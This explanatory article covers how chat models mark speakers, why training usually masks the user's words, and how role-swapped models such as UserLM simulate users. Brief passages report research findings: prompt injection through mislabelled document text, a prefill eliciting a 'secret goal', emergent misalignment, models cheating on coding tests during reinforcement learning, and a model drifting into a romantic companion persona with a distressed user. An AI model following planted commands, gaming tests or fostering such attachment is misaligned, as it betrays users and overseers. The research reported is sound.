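# Role reversal and speaker-label swapping in training conversational models

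## How a chat model is told who is speaking

A chat model such as ChatGPT or Claude processes a conversation as one continuous stream of text, in which labels mark whose message comes next. Developers usually train it to produce only the assistant's messages. In role reversal, the model produces the user's messages instead, because of its training, a prompt or a label. Researchers use role-reversed models to stand in for people when testing and training assistants. In speaker-label swapping, a researcher moves a message, word for word, from one speaker's label to another's and checks what changes, which helps show how far the model relies on the labels. This also matters for security, because a model that misidentifies the source of its text may follow a command planted in a document as if it came from the user, as Li, Li and colleagues note in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*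 (2026).

### From next-token prediction to an assistant

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, splits "tokenization" into "token" and "ization", and by the rule of thumb in Qwen's *Key Concepts* a token covers three to four characters of English. Given all the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. A program draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The probability of a whole text is then a product with one factor per token:

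P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, base their mathematical account of current models on this factorization, which has no term for a speaker. If the text is a conversation between two people, the network assigns probabilities to both people's words in the same way.

Developers first train the network to predict text from a very large collection of books, articles, code and forum threads. The resulting base model continues any text with something plausible, so it can already serve as a crude assistant. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the traditional method, which is to write a transcript between a human and an "Assistant", stop where the Assistant's next line should begin, and let the base model fill it in. One team in 2021 put fourteen sample conversations before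 the real one to set the tone.

In post-training, the next stage, developers use example dialogues and rewards to adjust the model so that the Assistant's lines come closer to what they want. Marks and colleagues think of the Assistant as a character in a text, distinct from the network that produces the text, and they see post-training as mostly a refinement of that character. They are unsure how complete this picture is, but the distinction between character and network is useful either way. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that the base model has no fixed side in a conversation. The researchers trained models to write as users and got better results starting from base models than from finished assistants. They concluded that a base model is neutral and that post-training can take it towards either role.

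### One conversation as a stream of tokens

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) described dialogue systems that marked speakers with a name and a colon, much as a play script does, and removed those cues before the user saw the reply. Many later models mark speakers with control tokens, which are special vocabulary entries that represent structure rather than ordinary text. Qwen has one that opens a turn and one that ends it. A chat template is a fixed format for turning a list of messages into a single sequence with these markers, and its role label identifies whose message follows.

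Suppose a passenger writes two messages about a cancelled flight and gets two replies. In Qwen's layout, with the markers put into words and the line breaks left out, the stream is:

> *turn opens* user: The airline cancelled my flight to Lisbon. Can I get my money back? *turn ends* *turn opens* assistant: Yes. You can ask the airline for a full refund. *turn ends* *turn opens* user: I still need to be there by Friday. *turn ends* *turn opens* assistant: Then ask for a seat on another flight instead of the refund. *turn ends*

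In some chat formats, all turns share the same opening and closing markers, and only the role label differs. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) suspect that this kind of format gives a model too weak a signal. The models they fine-tuned to distinguish system messages from user messages often relied on other cues, such as the type of task in a message or how close the message was to the start of the text.

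Templates vary from model to model. *Know When To Fold 'Em* (2026) lists five small open models with five different patterns, one of which uses the plain words "User" and "Assistant" with colons. The template in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) labels the assistant's side "model". Even two descendants of one base model can differ: Mistral-7B-Instruct marks where a user message starts and ends, while Zephyr-7B labels both speakers. According to Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates*, such models would perform drastically worse with the wrong control tokens. A base model has no particular template until someone trains it on one.

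A role label names a slot in the template, and the text in that slot can come from anywhere. Qwen's template puts tool results, such as those from a flight search, in a special kind of user message, although no user wrote them. A developer can also write the first words of the assistant's reply and have the model continue from there. This is called a prefill, and Hugging Face recommends it for getting answers in a set format. Marks and colleagues describe a case in which Claude Opus 4 was asked what made it different from other AI assistants. The prefill, written by someone else but labeled as the assistant's, seemed to show the model musing about not revealing its secret goal, and it broke off just before the goal. The model completed the sentence with "making paperclips". Marks and colleagues interpret this as a stock villain from stories about AI, since nothing in the model's training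 would plausibly have rewarded an interest in paperclips.

### Why the reply stops

To get the second reply, the software sends the stream up to and including the last "assistant" label, and the network continues from there. Hugging Face warns that without this final label, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. For example, after "I still need to be there by Friday" it might add "and I've already checked a bag".

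The reply ends because the model produces the end-of-turn token. *The Illusion of Friendship* (2026) stresses that an end token is part of the vocabulary and that the model picks it by probability, like any other token. The harness is the program that passes messages to the model and relays its output and actions. When it detects the end-of-turn token, it stops sampling and waits for the passenger. It can also stop for other reasons. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, a guide for programmers who build on Claude, lists several, including a length limit, a string of text the programmer chose in advance, and a request to run a tool.

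The same guide contains a small piece of evidence that ending a turn is a learned habit. When programmers add their own text after every tool result, Claude may return an empty reply. The history shows user text after each tool result, so the model ends its turn to fit the pattern.

If the harness ignored the end-of-turn token after the second reply and kept sampling, nothing in the network would stop it. The model would probably write a marker that opens a turn, the label "user", and a third message from the passenger. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), a study of bar exam questions, reports a similar problem. Llama 2, a model from 2023, answered the question it had received, then kept writing until it reached the length limit, inventing another question with its own answer options. A script had to look for the words that opened the invented question and delete everything after them.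 Further training on examples reduced the problem.

Newer models end their turns more reliably, but they can still write the user's turns. In *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026) let 11 open models answer a question, then added a user label and sampled again. They had to modify the chat templates to do this, but they used the same network for both speakers. The resulting user turns were often poor. For instance, a model might repeat the original question instead of reacting to the answer. The restriction to one speaker comes from training and software, and anyone who controls the software can remove it.

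The program that runs the conversation has to insert the speaker labels correctly. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, where a model learned to act as a seller, the program that supplied the buyer's messages had to add the markers that label the buyer's turns. The researchers worked out these markers separately for each version of the model, tested them on a longer conversation before training, and checked afterwards that none had appeared in text the buyer could see.

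### Training, generating and relabelling

Researchers do three different things with a conversation like the one about the flight.

Developers can train a model on the user's turns. Normally a loss mask, which determines which tokens count towards the training error, excludes the passenger's words, so the model receives them as context but isn't directly trained to produce them. A developer can remove the mask so that both speakers' words count, or swap the roles so that only the user's side is the output, which is called role-swapped fine-tuning. Naous and colleagues do this by splitting a conversation with K user turns into K + 1 training examples, so the flight conversation would give three. In the first, the model gets a short summary of what the passenger wants and has to write the opening message. In the second, it also gets that message and the first reply, and has to write the message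 about Friday. In the third, it gets the whole conversation and has to produce a special token meaning that the user has left. Assistants have no equivalent token, because their end-of-turn token passes the turn to the user without ending the conversation.

A chat model can also generate the user's turns without being trained to do so. One way is to append a user label after an assistant reply and sample from the model. The more common way is to instruct an ordinary assistant to play the user, such as a passenger whose flight has been cancelled. The results look alike, but in the second method the model writes the passenger's lines under the assistant label, where post-training has taught it to be helpful.

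The remaining operation is the label swap, which changes a message's speaker label but keeps its text fixed. "You can ask the airline for a full refund" appears once as the assistant's message and once as the user's, and the researcher compares what the model does next, or what happens inside it. Li and colleagues put each of their test messages under an assistant label, a user label and a system label, which marks instructions for the whole conversation. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) keeps the text identical down to the byte and records the exact role markers for each model, so that others can check that nothing else has changed. Wang and colleagues swapped two messages at once, putting the system's text under the user's label and the user's text under the system's. The output should have changed if the model relied on the labels, but it mostly stayed the same, which is how they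 found that the model relied on the type of task.

### Three ways to get the speakers wrong

Several different mistakes are easy to confuse with one another, partly because "role" can mean a label, a job in the conversation or a personality.

A model can write the other party's turn. For example, after suggesting another flight, it might end its turn, open a new one under the user's label, and write "Fine, book me on Thursday", which the passenger never sent. The words fit the label, and if the harness lets the text through, a model with a booking tool may then buy the ticket. This is the easiest of the failures for software to catch, because the stray message usually comes with a marker. Catching it is harder when the model announces the new speaker in ordinary words, as Llama 2 did with its invented exam questions.

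A model can also take over the other party's role while staying within its own turn. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) had pairs of AI agents negotiate, each with its own instructions. In one conversation, the agent booking a hotel room for a customer started to talk like the hotel and proposed a package. The hotel's agent then accepted the package from its own customer. In the flight case, the equivalent would be a passenger's agent that writes "We can offer you a seat on Thursday. Shall I confirm it?" Every marker is in the right place, so a harness that checks only markers will not detect the problem. Shekkizhar and colleagues call this echoing, and they used another language model to look for it in whole transcripts.

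A model can also misremember who wrote an earlier message. Suppose the assistant suggested the other flight, but when the passenger asks whose idea it was, the assistant replies that it was the passenger's. Here nobody has written anyone else's turn, and the assistant is still doing its own job. Li and colleagues test for this error by asking a model who wrote a given message. They count an answer as right if it matches the message's label, regardless of who actually wrote the text, because a deployed model has only its context to go on. Some misattributions will therefore come from the harness. If the harness labels the assistant's suggestion "user", a model that reads the labels correctly will attribute the suggestion to the passenger.

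A change of persona is different from confusion about who is speaking. The model still answers in its own turn, as the assistant, and distinguishes its own messages from the user's, but it has become sarcastic, mystical or devoted to the user. Anthropic tracked this drift in open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families over thousands of simulated conversations. The models stayed close to their usual character when helping with code, but moved steadily away from it in conversations that resembled therapy or pressed them about their own nature. In one such conversation, Llama 3.3 gradually presented itself as the romantic companion of a user in distress. This was a serious failure, but the model did not confuse its own role with the user's.

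## What happens when training counts the user's words

In supervised fine-tuning, the part of post-training that uses example conversations, a model tries to predict each token of the example. The training program takes the probability that the model gave to the actual next token, and the negative logarithm of that probability is the token's loss. Training adjusts the network to bring the average loss down. Developers can give each role's tokens a different weight in that average:

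L = −(1/N) Σₜ w(rₜ) log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is a token, rₜ is the role whose message contains it, w(rₜ) is the weight for that role, and N is the number of tokens with a weight above 0. The usual loss mask gives the assistant's tokens a weight of 1 and the user's a weight of 0. If both weights are 1, the formula is the one developers use to train base models. The prompt loss weight is the weight on everything before the reply.

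Even when the user's words have a weight of 0, training can change how the network processes the passenger's question about the cancelled flight if the change improves the reply.

In conversations with several replies, the mask commonly counts either only the final reply or every assistant turn, according to Manning, a publisher of programming books. *Stranger, Fan, or Peer?* (2026) uses the final-turn mask for dialogues between characters, so the characters' biographies and earlier lines serve only as context. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) locates the reply by formatting each conversation twice, once up to the point where the assistant should begin and once in full, and taking the difference. The difference includes the end-of-turn token, so the model also learns when to stop. Role-swapped fine-tuning, as in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative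 LLM Assistants* (2026), reverses the mask so that the user's turns count instead of the assistant's.

### Arguments about the mask

The main argument for masking is that an assistant has to answer users' questions but doesn't need to invent them. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), counting the prompt wastes part of the training signal and can lead a model to memorize prompts. Memorization is a particular concern when thousands of examples start with the same system message, because the model trains on that text repeatedly.

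Another argument against counting the user's words comes from reinforcement learning, where a model generates text and training makes rewarded text more likely. When a model searches for flights, for example, the resulting text mixes its own words with the search results. The rule in *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, is to leave out every token the model did not write, since it makes no sense to reward the model for the search engine's output. This argument is weaker for supervised fine-tuning, where people or other models have usually written the example replies too, so the choice depends on what the developer wants the model to learn.

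The argument against masking prompts is that replies can provide poor training signal when they are short or few. A model trained only on a thousand one-line answers may memorize them. Predicting the prompts as well gives it more varied text to fit, which can keep it from overfitting to the answers. Prompts also contain information about what tasks look like.

The effect of a prompt loss weight depends on the lengths of the prompt and the reply. If every token has about the same loss, a 900-token prompt with a weight of 0.1 counts as much as 90 reply tokens. With a 100-token reply, that prompt supplies 90/190 of the loss, or about 47%. At the same weight, a 20-token prompt with a 200-token reply supplies 2/202, or about 1%.

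| Prompt loss weight | Share of loss from a 900-token prompt with a 100-token reply | Share of loss from a 20-token prompt with a 200-token reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 8% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 47% | 1% |
| 1 | 90% | 9% |

The user's words can therefore contribute almost nothing to the training signal in one dataset and about half of it in another. Their share also depends on how predictable the text is. If the user's words have twice the average loss of the assistant's, the 47% becomes 64%.

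### Early studies of the prompt loss weight

Until January 2024, OpenAI's fine-tuning service had a prompt loss weight with a default of 0.01, which the company said could stabilize training when replies were short. Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024), in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, tested ten values of the weight on two Llama models and three versions of the Alpaca dataset. In two versions, the replies were several times longer than the prompts, and the weight had no clear effect. In the third, the replies were less than a tenth as long as the prompts, and a weight of about 0.24 gave the best overall results. Contrary to OpenAI's explanation, small weights made the training loss fluctuate more. But they also kept the network closer to its original state, which suggests that they limited overfitting.

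The gains reached about twenty percentage points on the two benchmarks that required long answers, where the best weight was close to 1, but stayed below two points on multiple-choice and short-answer tests. Part of the reason may be how the researchers built the short-reply dataset. They reversed existing examples, so the model received a long answer and had to produce the instruction behind it. A high prompt weight therefore trained the model to write those long answers. If this explains the gains, the model learned a skill from text in the prompt and used it in its replies.

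In *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) gave prompts and replies the same weight but left chat-template tokens out of the loss. On two datasets with long prompts and short replies, this roughly doubled how often a judge model preferred the trained model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model, from 4.4% to 9.8% on one and from 5.1% to 10.1% on the other. On LIMA, a set of about a thousand carefully chosen examples, the rate barely changed (33.1% and 32.9%). They also found signs of less overfitting. After training on LIMA, the model also trained on prompts was slightly worse at predicting the replies in its training data, but better at predicting replies from another dataset. They did not recommend the method as a general replacement for masking.

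### Weighted Instruction Tuning

Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, varied both the prompt weight and the reply weight, an approach they call Weighted Instruction Tuning. They used five base models with one to eight billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. They trained each model separately on three datasets, which were a cleaned version of Alpaca with 52,000 examples, 150,000 examples from the mixed collection Tülu-v2, and LIMA. For each of the fifteen combinations of model and dataset, they tried every pairing of six prompt weights and six reply weights from 0 to 1, except the pairing with both at 0, which would mean no training. This came to 35 training runs per combination and 525 in all.

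They tested every model on five benchmarks. MMLU has multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, and BBH has problems that require several steps of reasoning. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can verify, while AlpacaEval and MT-Bench use a judge model to rate conversation. Across the fifteen combinations, the usual mask never had the best average score, and equal weights of 1 had it only once. The best weights improved the average score by about 6.55% relative to the mask. The researchers recommend a prompt weight between 0 and 0.5 and a reply weight between 0.5 and 1.

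The gains varied widely around the average. Six combinations gained between 10% and about 20%, and the other nine gained less than 5%. Llama-3-8B improved by more than 10% on all three datasets, but Llama-3.2-3B improved by less than 2% on each. The largest gain, for Mistral-7B on Alpaca, came from a prompt weight of 0.6 and a reply weight of 0.4, both outside their recommended ranges.

Chatterjee and colleagues may overstate the case against the mask. They picked the best of 35 settings using the same benchmarks that measured the gain, which favours lucky runs. Even if all 35 settings were equally good, any particular one would have about a 65% chance of never coming first in fifteen combinations. When they looked at each benchmark separately, the best prompt weight was 0 in 32 of 75 cases, more often than any other value. The reply weight was often below 1 in these comparisons, but when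 the prompt weight is 0, the user's words don't count towards the loss, and lowering the reply weight only multiplies the whole loss by a constant, which can act like a lower learning rate.

The large gains are harder to explain by luck. When the researchers further trained every model to prefer better replies over worse ones, models from the weighted runs were still better starting points. In many cases, training on the prompts alone made a base model better at following instructions. A small prompt weight is worth trying when prompts are long and replies are short, with a separate set of tasks to choose the value, but there is little to gain when prompts are short and replies are long.

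### Changing the user's words without counting them

The user's messages can matter even when their weight is 0. In *PersonaFactory*, Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) had models rewrite the user's messages in existing conversations to sound like particular people, with their own typos, slang and punctuation, while aiming to keep each request the same. They then trained Apertus-v1.5-8B, a base model, on four versions of the same 79,817 conversations. The scores below are averages over three training runs. GSM8K is a set of school maths problems.

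| Training conversations | IFEval, strict (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original user turns and replies | 67.9 | 70.1 |
| Original user turns, newly generated replies | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| Restyled user turns, original replies | 64.1 | 69.6 |
| Restyled user turns, replies written for them | 69.7 | 67.0 |

Restyling only the user's messages lowered the IFEval score by 3.8 points. With replies written for the restyled messages, the score was higher than with the original conversations, although the GSM8K score fell by about three points. Two judge models also chose this version over the one with mismatched replies in 57% to 60% of comparisons, after a correction for length. No version made the models noticeably better at handling messy prompts.

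Doan and colleagues computed the loss "on every assistant turn", which implies that they masked the user's tokens. Their experiment therefore tests how the user's words affect training as context, and it can't show what would happen if the loss included them. By a strict check, only about three in four rewritten turns kept exactly the same request, so some of the original replies would have ignored something the new message asked for. These mismatches probably caused the harm, because they train a model not to follow instructions.

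### Leakage from the user's turns to the assistant

Real users insult assistants, state falsehoods and ask for help with crimes. If training counts their words, the model learns to produce such text under the user label, and some of it might also appear in the assistant's replies. Shi and colleagues warn that toxic instructions in the training data could cause undesirable outputs, but they did not test this.

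A direct test would use conversations in which users express harmful or odd views and the assistant responds normally. Researchers would train one copy of a model with the user's words masked, as usual, and another with them counted, then question both as assistants. A non-exhaustive literature search found no such experiment. The closest research is on emergent misalignment, in which training on one kind of harmful content, such as bad medical advice, makes a model harmful on unrelated topics. In that research, the harmful text is usually in the assistant's turns. The benchmark in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, for example, masks the user and system turns, so it can't detect leakage from the user's turns.

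There is also direct evidence of leakage in the opposite direction, from the assistant's turns to the user's. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (Nguyen, 2026) used a test devised by Marks and colleagues. In the test, a user writes that a coin flip will decide whether the assistant gets a harmless task or a harmful one, and the message breaks off just before the result. The model predicts the user's next word, and for a fair coin it should give each side a probability of 50%. Base models stayed close to that. Most models trained as assistants favoured the side that led to the harmless task, with a probability of about 83% for Qwen 2.5 14B and 54% for Llama 3.1 8B. Nguyen then tested versions of these models that had been trained on bad advice in the assistant's turns only. After training on risky financial advice, the Llama model's probability for the harmless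 side dropped to about 42%. The larger Qwen models moved in the same direction but still favoured the harmless task.

So training that never counted a user's word changed what the models expected users to write. This makes leakage from user to assistant more plausible, since both speakers share one network, but the two directions need not be equally strong. Post-training makes the assistant unusually prominent in the network, so a trait learned from users may spread less. Leakage also depends on the kind of training. One version of the open model OLMo developed the preference for the harmless side when developers trained it on pairs of better and worse chat replies. The other version, trained on comparisons of reasoning instead, never developed it.

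*Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned Kimi-K2.6 on 8,000 short stories about people. In one set, half of the stories had helpful characters and half had characters asking for help. Each type of character had its own odd habit, such as bringing up bees when told not to do something. After training, the assistant showed the helpers' habit in about 30% of test conversations and the help-seekers' habit in about 20%. The assistant can therefore pick up behaviour from characters in a user's position. However, the stories were in the assistant's turns, so the model learned both habits under the assistant label. The experiment shows that a difference in role within the text does little to stop the assistant from picking up a habit, but it doesn't test whether the user label would do more.

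Some evidence suggests that markers can confine a behaviour to the contexts where they appear. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) trained models to give harmful medical answers between a start tag and an end tag. The models gave harmful answers when the tags were present and went back to normal without them. A user label could work in the same way, although in that training the user's message also explicitly asked for the tags. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) found a related effect without any training. Susceptible models became broadly misaligned when a prompt presented harmful answers as behaviour to continue, but less so when it presented them as evidence to consult.

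Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tried to predict when behaviour will stay in the context where a model learned it. They propose that a model has a default persona that influences its behaviour in every context, along with local personas that particular instructions bring out. Training that changes the default should spread widely, while training that changes a local persona should stay narrow. They taught Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B four behaviours, including mentioning goblins and cheating on coding tests, under 15 different system messages, which gave 120 fine-tuned models. For each one they measured narrowness, Δ:

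Δ = (rate of the behaviour in the training context) − (average rate in other contexts)

Before training, Zhao and colleagues had also measured how far each system message moved the model's internal activations from their state under the default prompt. System messages that moved them further produced narrower behaviour, with average correlations of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. They then replaced some of the trained models' activations with those from before training. This had more effect at the tokens that open the assistant's turn when the behaviour had spread widely, and at the system message when the behaviour was narrow.

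These contexts were all system messages, so applying the result to role labels is a guess. If it does apply, leakage from the user's turns would depend on how much the model's internal state while writing as the user resembles its state as the assistant. Nguyen's results suggest that these states overlap more in finished assistants than in base models, so counting the user's words might be riskier late in post-training. The order of training could matter too. When Zhao and colleagues first trained a model to mention goblins under the default prompt, the same behaviour was much less narrow when learned later under other prompts, with Δ falling from 63.5 to 4.8 percentage points. They also limited the spread by penalizing changes to a chosen persona during training. In reinforcement learning, this penalty cut cheating on coding tests from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tried,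 while keeping the accuracy gains.

A test of leakage would also have to measure how well the model learned the trained behaviour. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained five models to give unsafe advice on one topic and tested them on others. After a standard statistical transformation, the rate of unsafe advice on a new topic followed roughly a straight line when plotted against the rate on the training topic, and the line was similar across most models. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the line, so less spread usually meant that the model had learned less. If a model trained on hostile users remained a polite assistant, researchers would therefore need to check that it had learned to write hostile user messages. The slope of the line also depended on which layers of the network Mukherjee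 and colleagues trained. For unsafe medical advice spreading to do-it-yourself advice, it was 0.63 when they trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three.

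## Training a model to write as the user

Researchers simulated users long before chat models existed. *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System* (Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues, 2007) describes a simulated tourist used to train a spoken system that recommended bars, hotels and restaurants. The tourist had a goal, made up of constraints (a central bar that serves beer) and requests (the bar's name, address and phone number). It also had an agenda, a stack of things still to say, with a goodbye at the bottom. On each turn, the program took one or more items off the top. If the system offered a wine bar by mistake, the program added a correction to the top. After training on these simulated dialogues, the system found a suitable venue in 145 of 160 dialogues with 40 real people.

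Many researchers call this approach rule-based, although *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) classifies it as a probabilistic framework. Developers often set the probabilities by hand, which *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems* (2019) describes as slow and error-prone even for a simple restaurant search, because there are so many special cases. Some simulators used neural networks for part of the job. In *A Sequence-to-Sequence Model for User Simulation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2016), a network learned to predict the user's next moves from the goal and the dialogue so far. The simulator in *A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues* (2016) kept the agenda and used a network only to turn each move into a sentence. These simulators chose from a fixed list of moves, such as stating a price range, which is enough for booking a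 table but not for a conversation in which the user may ask for anything.

### Early role-swapped models

In role-swapped fine-tuning, the model learns directly from what real users wrote, so it needs no list of moves. Kong, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *PlatoLM*, fine-tuned a Llama model on 20,000 conversations between people and ChatGPT, computing the loss only on the users' words. They then let this simulated user talk to ChatGPT and trained a new assistant on the resulting conversations. The simulated user had no goal and either opened with its own question or followed up on an exchange the researchers supplied.

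The model also had no way to end a conversation. Kong and colleagues decided against a special token for this because they expected the model to stop too early. More than half of the training conversations with up to ten rounds had only one or two. Instead, their program started a new conversation whenever the text passed 2,048 tokens.

In *Know You First and Be You Better*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model, USP, to write a user's messages from a profile of the user and the conversation so far. GPT-4o wrote the profiles from about 95,000 conversations, one for each, covering facts such as age, occupation and goals, as well as personality and writing style. The researchers then trained USP with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when the profile a program extracted from a simulated conversation resembled the original. This similarity made up 80% of the reward, and the rest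 came from a detector of AI-written text. Eight evaluators compared USP with GPT-4o playing users from the same profiles. They judged USP more authentic in 74% of cases and GPT-4o in 13%, with the rest tied.

### How UserLM learns from real conversations

In October 2025, Naous and colleagues introduced UserLM. It takes a short statement of the user's goal rather than a profile, and it learns to end conversations. They trained two versions, UserLM-1b and UserLM-8b, with one and eight billion parameters.

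The data came from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Many of its 478,498 English conversations began with nearly the same message, and one prompt template appeared in 81,196 of them. The researchers removed these near-duplicates, which don't represent ordinary use, leaving 384,336 conversations. They then split the data by user, so that nobody's conversations appeared in both the training set and the test set.

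Next, GPT-4o read each conversation and summarized the user's intent in a sentence, leaving out the details. For the cancelled flight, the intent might be "You are a user chatting with an assistant language model to get help with a cancelled flight". With this intent, role-swapped fine-tuning on the flight conversation uses these three samples:

| Sample | What the model receives | What the model learns to write |
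|---|---|---|
| 1 | The intent | "The airline cancelled my flight to Lisbon. Can I get my money back?" |
| 2 | The intent, the first message and the reply about a refund | "I still need to be there by Friday." |
| 3 | The intent and the whole conversation | The end-of-conversation token |

For a conversation with K user turns, the training loss is:

L = −Σₖ log P(uₖ | I, u₁, a₁, …, uₖ₋₁, aₖ₋₁), for k = 1 to K + 1

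Here I is the intent, uₖ is the user's kth message, and aₖ is the assistant's reply to it. When k = K + 1, uₖ is the end-of-conversation token. The 343,951 training conversations gave 1,047,930 samples, or about three per conversation. On average, about two of these taught the model to write a user message, and one taught it when to stop. Training UserLM-8b took about nine and a half days on four GPUs.

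The simulator needs an intent, but a vague one. Without an intent, a researcher testing an assistant on cancelled flights can't get the simulator to bring them up. If the intent included every detail, such as Lisbon, the refund and Friday, the simulator could copy them out, probably all in the first message. With only the general aim, it has to choose the words, invent plausible details and decide when to mention them. Naous and colleagues also trained models without intents. Giving these models an intent later still improved their predictions of users' messages, but models trained with intents benefited more.

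### How well the models predict real users

Naous and colleagues first measured perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss over the text's N tokens, so lower is better. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. The researchers computed it for the words of real users in the WildChat test set and in PRISM, a separate collection of 8,011 conversations that none of the user models had trained on.

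| Model | PRISM, with intent | PRISM, no intent | WildChat, with intent | WildChat, no intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UserLM-8b | 7.42 | 14.92 | 4.33 | 5.60 |
| UserLM-1b | 10.33 | 18.58 | 7.78 | 8.30 |
| USP-8b | 30.16 | 50.91 | 21.78 | 32.08 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, assistant | 20.80 | 35.02 | 16.08 | 26.08 |
| Llama 3 8B, assistant | 36.29 | 40.25 | 21.40 | 26.19 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 40.86 | 89.98 | 48.13 | 98.29 |

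UserLM has an advantage in the WildChat columns because it trained on other conversations from the same collection, so PRISM is the fairer test. The intents help every model because GPT-4o wrote them after reading the messages that the models had to predict. They suit UserLM best, since USP trained on long profiles. But even without an intent, UserLM-8b's perplexity on PRISM was less than half that of USP or any prompted assistant. The difference was largest for the user's first message.

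Both UserLM models started from base models. When Naous and colleagues started from assistants instead, perplexity on PRISM was 18.45 for the smaller model and 27.25 for the larger one, far above the 10.33 and 7.42 in the table. Yet before this training, the 8B base model predicted users' messages worse than the assistant did. Part of the reason for its weaker start may be that a base model hasn't learned the chat template, which training soon fixes. An assistant's habits may be harder to remove. Naous and colleagues suggest that assistants learn from polished synthetic text, which is unlike what users type, while much of a base model's training text comes from people.

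A detector of AI-written text gave the 8B model's messages an average score of 80% for being human when training started from the base model, but only 57% when it started from the assistant. However, the version that started from the assistant was slightly better at staying in the user's role (95.45% against 93.95%) and at keeping to its intent (97.75% against 94.65%).

### Six tests of behaviour

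Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a real user's next words, not how it behaves when it writes its own turns in a conversation. Naous and colleagues therefore ran six further tests. They compared the trained models with assistants prompted to act as users. The prompt asked for occasional typos, little effort and information spread over several turns.

| Test | Prompted GPT-4o | USP-8b | UserLM-8b | Real users |
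|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of first messages (%) | 74.42 | 94.37 | 94.55 | 94.01 |
| Words shared with the intent (%, lower is better) | 7.68 | 6.33 | 2.69 | 1.68 |
| Ending when the real user did (F1) | 1.38 | 21.31 | 63.54 | – |
| Detector's score for human writing (%) | 3.31 | 77.73 | 80.21 | 90.15 |
| Staying in the user's role (%) | 38.85 | 98.05 | 93.95 | – |
| Keeping to the intent (%) | 70.95 | 97.55 | 94.65 | – |

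The first test compares the vocabulary of 2,000 opening messages. The second counts how many words a user's messages share with the intent, ignoring common words such as "the". Naous and colleagues treat a low overlap as a sign that the model rephrases the intent and reveals it gradually, but off-topic messages would also produce a low overlap.

The third test checks whether the model ends a conversation at the same point as the real user. F1 combines the share of the model's endings that were correct with the share of real endings it found. GPT-4o almost never ended a conversation. USP's score is hard to compare with UserLM's because USP was only told to use the end token, while UserLM was trained on it. For the fourth test, the detector Pangram rated 2,000 opening messages of 50 to 200 tokens.

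To test whether a simulator stays in the user's role, the researchers started a conversation in which the user asks a multiple-choice question and the assistant says it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. The simulator writes the next message and fails if it names one or two of the options. GPT-4o failed in about 61% of cases. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) have since studied this return to the assistant's role in models' internal activations, in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*. A similar test checks whether the simulator keeps to the intent. The assistant can't answer a question and suggests another topic, and a second model judges whether the simulator insists on its original question, as it should.

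USP scored only three or four points higher than UserLM-8b on both of these tests. It isn't clear that a higher score is more realistic, because real users sometimes offer a guess or accept a change of subject, and the researchers had no human scores for comparison. The difference between GPT-4o and the trained models is much too large to explain this way. GPT-4o also did worse than the smaller GPT-4o-mini, which stayed in the user's role 80.20% of the time. Naous and colleagues concluded that better assistants make worse simulated users.

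### Whether a harder simulator is more realistic

Naous and colleagues then used UserLM-8b to test GPT-4o as an assistant. They simulated 65 tasks ten times each. The tasks were school maths problems or short Python programs. GPT-4o solved 74.6% of them when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, but only 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. The researchers consider the lower score the more realistic estimate of how GPT-4o performs with real people.

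UserLM-8b was less predictable than the prompted assistant in ways that seem realistic. It repeated important information more often, its wording varied more, and the shortest and longest conversations about the same task averaged 2.1 and 6.7 turns, compared with 4.0 and 5.4 for GPT-4o. But the lower score doesn't show that these habits caused the assistant's difficulties. The results for maths and programming suggest another cause:

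| | Maths, GPT-4o as user | Maths, UserLM-8b as user | Programming, GPT-4o as user | Programming, UserLM-8b as user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task information revealed (%) | 97.1 | 76.5 | 79.1 | 76.6 |
| Conversations with invented demands (%) | 0.5 | 40.2 | 1.1 | 45.5 |
| Tasks solved (%) | 85 | 46 | 70 | 63 |

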